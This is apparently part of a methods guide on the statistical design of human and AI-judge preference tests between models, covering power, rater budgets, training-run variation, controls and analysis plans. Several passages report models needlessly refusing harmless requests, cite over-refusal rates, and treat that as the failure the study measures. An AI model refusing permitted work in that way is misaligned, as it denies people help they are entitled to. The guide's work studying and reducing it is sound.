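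Those numbers are a poor guide for a team comparing two similar models. The 3,180 judgments covered 276 pairs of systems, or about 12 per pair. That is enough to rank systems of very different quality, but not to detect a 54 per cent win rate between two similar ones.

Simulated power is an estimate. Wang and colleagues ran 300 simulations for each panel size, so the 92 per cent figure has a 95 per cent interval of 89 to 95. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study of how language affects AI models' efficiency, requires the lower end of such an interval to reach 90 per cent. Eighty listeners would narrowly fail this rule, at 89 per cent. Running 10,000 simulations would reduce the uncertainty to about half a percentage point either way.

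The assumptions are usually a bigger source of error. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) simulated small, medium and large versions of an effect from an earlier Italian study, and chose about 80 people per country because that gave 80 per cent power for the medium version. Power would be lower if the real effect were small. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) suggests asking a language model to invent plausible ratings, including some that break the planned analysis. This could reveal a faulty analysis early, but invented ratings can't show how much real raters vary.

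### Dividing the budget among raters, prompts and answers

Researchers disagree about whether to collect more ratings per item or to rate more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) resampled nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. It recommends one rating per item, so that a fixed budget covers as many items as possible.

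*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that the smallest adequate budgets almost always had more than ten ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 could be worthwhile.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that many raters per item are useful for capturing the range of opinion, such as what share of people find a comment toxic. If the aim is only to match the majority's view, adding items usually helps more than adding raters. The team wants an average win rate. A second vote on the same prompt partly repeats the first, so the team should use a new prompt for each vote if it can.

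If the team had so few prompts that it had to use each one three times, and votes on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would rise from 1.64 to about 1.84. The preference test would then need about 3,020 decisive judgments instead of 2,690. This increase is modest, so reusing good prompts may be better than adding poor ones.

Riley and colleagues also recommend giving raters equal workloads. Many rating websites let people rate as much as they like, so a few fast workers can supply a large share of the votes. If ten of the 84 raters supplied half the votes, the design effect would be about 2.55 instead of 1.64.

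Each rater should also receive a random selection of prompts. In simulations for *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, giving each batch of items its own group of raters increased the number of ratings needed on some measures from 500 to 2,500. The simulations made one model clearly worse by randomly changing 30 per cent of its responses, so detecting a smaller difference, such as a 54 per cent win rate, would take many more ratings.

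A model may also give different answers to the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that models switched between refusing and complying on 19.4 per cent of prompts at a temperature of 1, and on 7.8 per cent at 0. Judging each prompt by a single answer misclassified 7.6 per cent of them. This variation is a serious problem for a list of prompts that a model handles badly, but it matters much less for an average over thousands of prompts.

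Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example with right-or-wrong scores and questions of evenly spread difficulty. Scoring two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Extra answers cost little when software scores them, but a human vote costs the same whether the prompt is old or new, so the team should use each vote on a new prompt.

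Lowering the temperature to make answers more consistent can be counterproductive because it can increase the variance between questions. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across questions. At a temperature of 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples that variance. The team should use the temperature that its users will get.

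### Why more raters can't replace a second training run

The calculations so far cover uncertainty from raters and prompts, but not from training. *Safety for Whom?* trained a model with three recipes, using two random seeds for each. Changing only the seed shifted the refusal rate on harmless requests by up to 8 percentage points, and the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests by up to 2.3. These were the largest gaps at any stage of training, so typical gaps were smaller.

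Under the earlier assumptions about ties and refusals, an 8-point gap in refusal rates would produce a win rate of 55 per cent. Two models trained by the same method could therefore differ by more than the team is trying to detect.

Suppose that retraining both models shifts the win rate with a standard deviation of 2 points. The chance of detecting a true average win rate of 54 per cent would then be:

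| Pairs of training runs | Decisive judgments in total | Standard error, points | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,772 | 2.3 | 40% |
| 1 | 5,544 | 2.2 | 45% |
| 1 | Unlimited | 2.0 | 52% |
| 2 | 2,772 | 1.9 | 57% |
| 5 | 2,772 | 1.5 | 75% |

Adding a second pair of runs does more for power than recruiting an unlimited number of raters. With two pairs, even unlimited raters would give only 81 per cent power, so the team needs at least three pairs to reach 90 per cent.

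The table assumes that the team already knows how much training runs vary. If the team has to estimate this from the five pairs, power falls from 75 to roughly 50 per cent. Records from earlier training runs could therefore be as useful as thousands of extra votes.

The team trains five models with each method and collects about 550 decisive votes on each pair. This keeps the planned 90 per cent power to detect an average difference between these particular models. The power to detect a difference between the methods themselves is lower, as the table shows.

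### Adding same-model pairs and a positive control

Each rater will also see six same-model pairs, half from old models and half from new ones, and four positive controls. With the 41 real comparisons, that makes 51 pairs. If each answer is 300 words long, reading them takes about two hours, so the team should spread the work over at least two sessions. It should also mix the extra pairs in with the rest, because raters who can spot them may treat them differently.

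Suppose raters name a winner in 65 per cent of same-model pairs and 80 per cent of pairs from different models. As in the taste tests, the extra decisive votes suggest that raters noticed differences between the models, even if the win rate is 50 per cent. With 504 same-model pairs, the team could reliably detect an increase of about 6 or 7 percentage points, if votes were independent. If the two shares are about the same, raters either noticed little difference or didn't care about it.

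Same-model pairs can also expose mistakes. If raters choose the left-hand answer 60 per cent of the time in these pairs, they are biased toward that side, and the team can check that it randomised the order of answers in the real comparisons.

For the positive control, the team could compare an old model with a copy of it, replacing 30 per cent of the copy's answers to harmless requests with real refusals. If raters always prefer an answer to a refusal and a fifth of pairs are ties, the unaltered model should win about 69 per cent of the votes that aren't ties. With 336 control pairs, a panel that reads carefully will almost certainly show a significant preference.

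Passing this test shows that raters were paying attention and disliked needless refusals, but not that they could detect a difference small enough to produce a 54 per cent win rate. A control with a difference that small would need as many judgments as the main comparison. Running two controls, with refusals in 30 and 15 per cent of answers, would give the team some reassurance if the larger difference produced the higher win rate.

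Building in a known difference is safer than relying on a model's reputation. Popp and colleagues chose four models that were far apart on a public leaderboard, which should have made them easy to rank. GPT-4 came first with all four rating methods, but pairwise comparison put Luminous-Base, the lowest-ranked model on the leaderboard, second. The researchers had used only the best and worst of 20 answers from each model, and Luminous-Base's best answer was very good. Its second place may therefore reflect the choice of answers more than a failure by the raters.

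### Choosing prompts and reporting how common they are

The new method should mainly affect responses to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the team uses only those requests in the preference test. If such requests make up 2 per cent of real conversations and raters split evenly on the rest, detecting the same preference in a random sample would take about 4 million decisive judgments.

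The team must choose the prompts without looking at the models' answers. If it kept only prompts that the old model refused and the new one answered, the new model would win almost every time, however many other requests it wrongly refused. Public test sets of harmless requests that sound alarming are a convenient source, as long as neither model was trained on them.

The team should then estimate separately how often such requests occur. If it finds 40 in a random sample of 2,000 conversations, the estimated share is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.4 to 2.6. If the new model answers about six more in every 100 of these requests, it would help in roughly 13 of every 10,000 conversations. That may be well worth having in a service with millions of users, but reporting that "54 per cent of people prefer the new model" would badly mislead readers about how often users would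 notice the improvement.

Harmful requests need the same treatment. They may be even rarer, but one dangerous answer can matter more than many needless refusals, so their weight shouldn't depend on frequency alone.

### Using AI judges as a screen

AI judges can help the team decide which comparisons to send to people. If the team had eight variants of the new method, testing them all with human raters would take more than 22,000 decisive votes. In Wang and colleagues' study, human judgments cost $333 per 1,000, while requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $5.10 per 1,000. The AI judge favoured the first recording about 59 per cent of the time, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. That doubled the cost per pair to about a thirtieth of the human cost.

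Gemini's ranking of the 24 systems correlated at 0.97 with the listeners' ranking. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also found AI models broadly comparable to human annotators in 14 studies. On tasks where people agreed more, agreement among them averaged 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and nearly all the AI models' agreement with people was between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other tasks, agreement was 0.28 among people and 0.29 to 0.44 between the AI models and people.

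These results support using AI judges to discard clearly worse variants. They don't show that an AI judge can detect a 54 per cent win rate, because a judge can agree with people on most items and still have a small bias toward one method. If a bias toward longer answers adds 3 points to the new model's win rate, the new model will appear to win 53 per cent of comparisons against an equally good model, however many AI judgments the team collects.

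Adding more AI judges may not remove the bias. Kohli, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families and found that their verdicts carried about as much information as two independent votes. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reported a kappa of 0.60 between two leading models from different companies that labelled 90 items, compared with 0.17 between the two human annotators. Such agreement may make a panel of AI judges look more reliable than it is.

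Before using a judge, the team should check that it gives consistent verdicts. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) make trivial changes to the judge's instructions, such as typing errors, line breaks and synonyms. They compare a judge with human raters only if its scores stay stable. The team could run the same check on pairwise verdicts, and include same-model pairs to measure the judge's position bias.

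The team should not screen variants with a judge that supplied training labels for either model, since the judge would probably favour answers that match its own preferences. People should also occasionally rate a variant that the judge rejected, so that the team can find out whether the screen is discarding good methods.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Card and colleagues recommend writing an analysis plan before collecting human ratings. Without one, a team can try several reasonable analyses and report the one that gives the clearest result, perhaps without realising it.

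The team can leave ties out or count each as half a win for both models. The choice changes the reported win rate but not the significance test, which depends on how wins and losses differ. If a fifth of votes are tied, a win rate of 54 per cent with ties left out becomes 53.2 per cent with ties counted as half-wins, so the equivalence margin must shrink from 4 points to 3.2. The team should also report how often raters named a winner separately from which model they favoured, as Jepsen and Jensen did.

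**Repeated judgments.** A standard error that allows for one person's votes being alike is

standard error = √[sum over raters of (votes for the new models − expected votes)²] ÷ total votes

A rater's expected number of votes for the new models is their number of decisive votes multiplied by the overall win rate. If the win rate is 54 per cent and a rater chooses the new models 20 times out of 33, the expected number is 17.8. The difference is about 2.2, and its square adds about 4.8 to the sum. In one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error.

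To draw conclusions about the methods, the analysis must also account for variation between training runs. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compared methods for reducing needless refusals, with five seeds each. The researchers drew a random sample of seeds, then a random sample of prompts within each seed, and repeated this 10,000 times to see how much the difference varied. The team could do the same and also resample raters. With only five seeds, however, this procedure tends to give intervals that are too narrow, so the team should also check the result with a t-test on the five win rates.

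**Multiple comparisons.** If the team tests five topics separately and the models are equally good on all of them, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23 per cent. The Holm procedure keeps that chance at 5 per cent by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.01, the next below 0.0125, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Meeting the 0.01 threshold takes about 42 per cent more judgments than meeting a threshold of 0.05 with the same power. The team therefore names the overall preference on harmless requests as its main test and treats differences between topics as ideas for later studies.

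Checking the results after each quarter of the votes and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 raises the risk of a false positive to about 13 per cent. The team can wait for all the votes before testing or require p below about 0.018 at each of the four checks.

The team should specify in the plan which raters it will exclude, such as those who finish impossibly fast. It shouldn't exclude raters for failing the positive control and then use the remaining votes to show that the panel passed it.

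The final report should give enough detail for others to check the design. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a standard form for describing such studies, has fields for the number and type of raters, the statistical power and a link to the script used to calculate it. Card and colleagues found that a third of the experiments they surveyed didn't report how many ratings each item received.

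### What each result would allow the team to say

If the correlation among each person's votes is 0.02 as planned, the 95 per cent interval will extend 2.4 points either side of the win rate, and the 90 per cent interval 2 points. An observed win rate above 52.4 per cent will show a preference for the new models, and one between 48 and 52 per cent will show that any preference is smaller than 4 points. A win rate between 52 and 52.4 per cent will be inconclusive, and this range will widen if each person's votes are more correlated than planned.

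The team would have to observe a win rate of at least 56.4 per cent to show that the true rate is above the 54 per cent needed to justify switching.

Each win rate in the table is the average over the five pairs of models, and raters pass the positive control unless the table shows otherwise.

| Result | What the team can say |
|---|---|
| The new models win 55% of decisive votes | "On these harmless requests, raters preferred the answers from these new models." |
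| The new models win 57% | "Raters preferred these new models by more than the 4 points we had set as our limit." |
| The new models win 51% | "Any overall preference between these models on these requests is smaller than 4 points." |
| The new models win 51%, and raters name a winner much more often than for same-model pairs | "Raters appear to have noticed differences between the models, but any overall preference is smaller than 4 points." |
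| The new models win 52.2% | "We could neither show a preference nor rule out one of 4 points." |
| The new models win 51%, but raters fail the positive control | "This panel missed a large difference, so we can't draw a conclusion from the even split." |
| The new models win 55%, but the test on harmful requests can't rule out a 3-point rise in unsafe answers | "Raters preferred these new models on harmless requests, but we have not shown that they are safe enough to replace the old ones." |
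| The new models win 55%, and the interval stays above 50% after allowing for variation between training runs | "With this starting model and training data, the new method tends to produce answers that raters prefer on these requests." |
| AI judges prefer the new models, and no people have rated them | "AI judges preferred these new models, so they are worth testing with people." |
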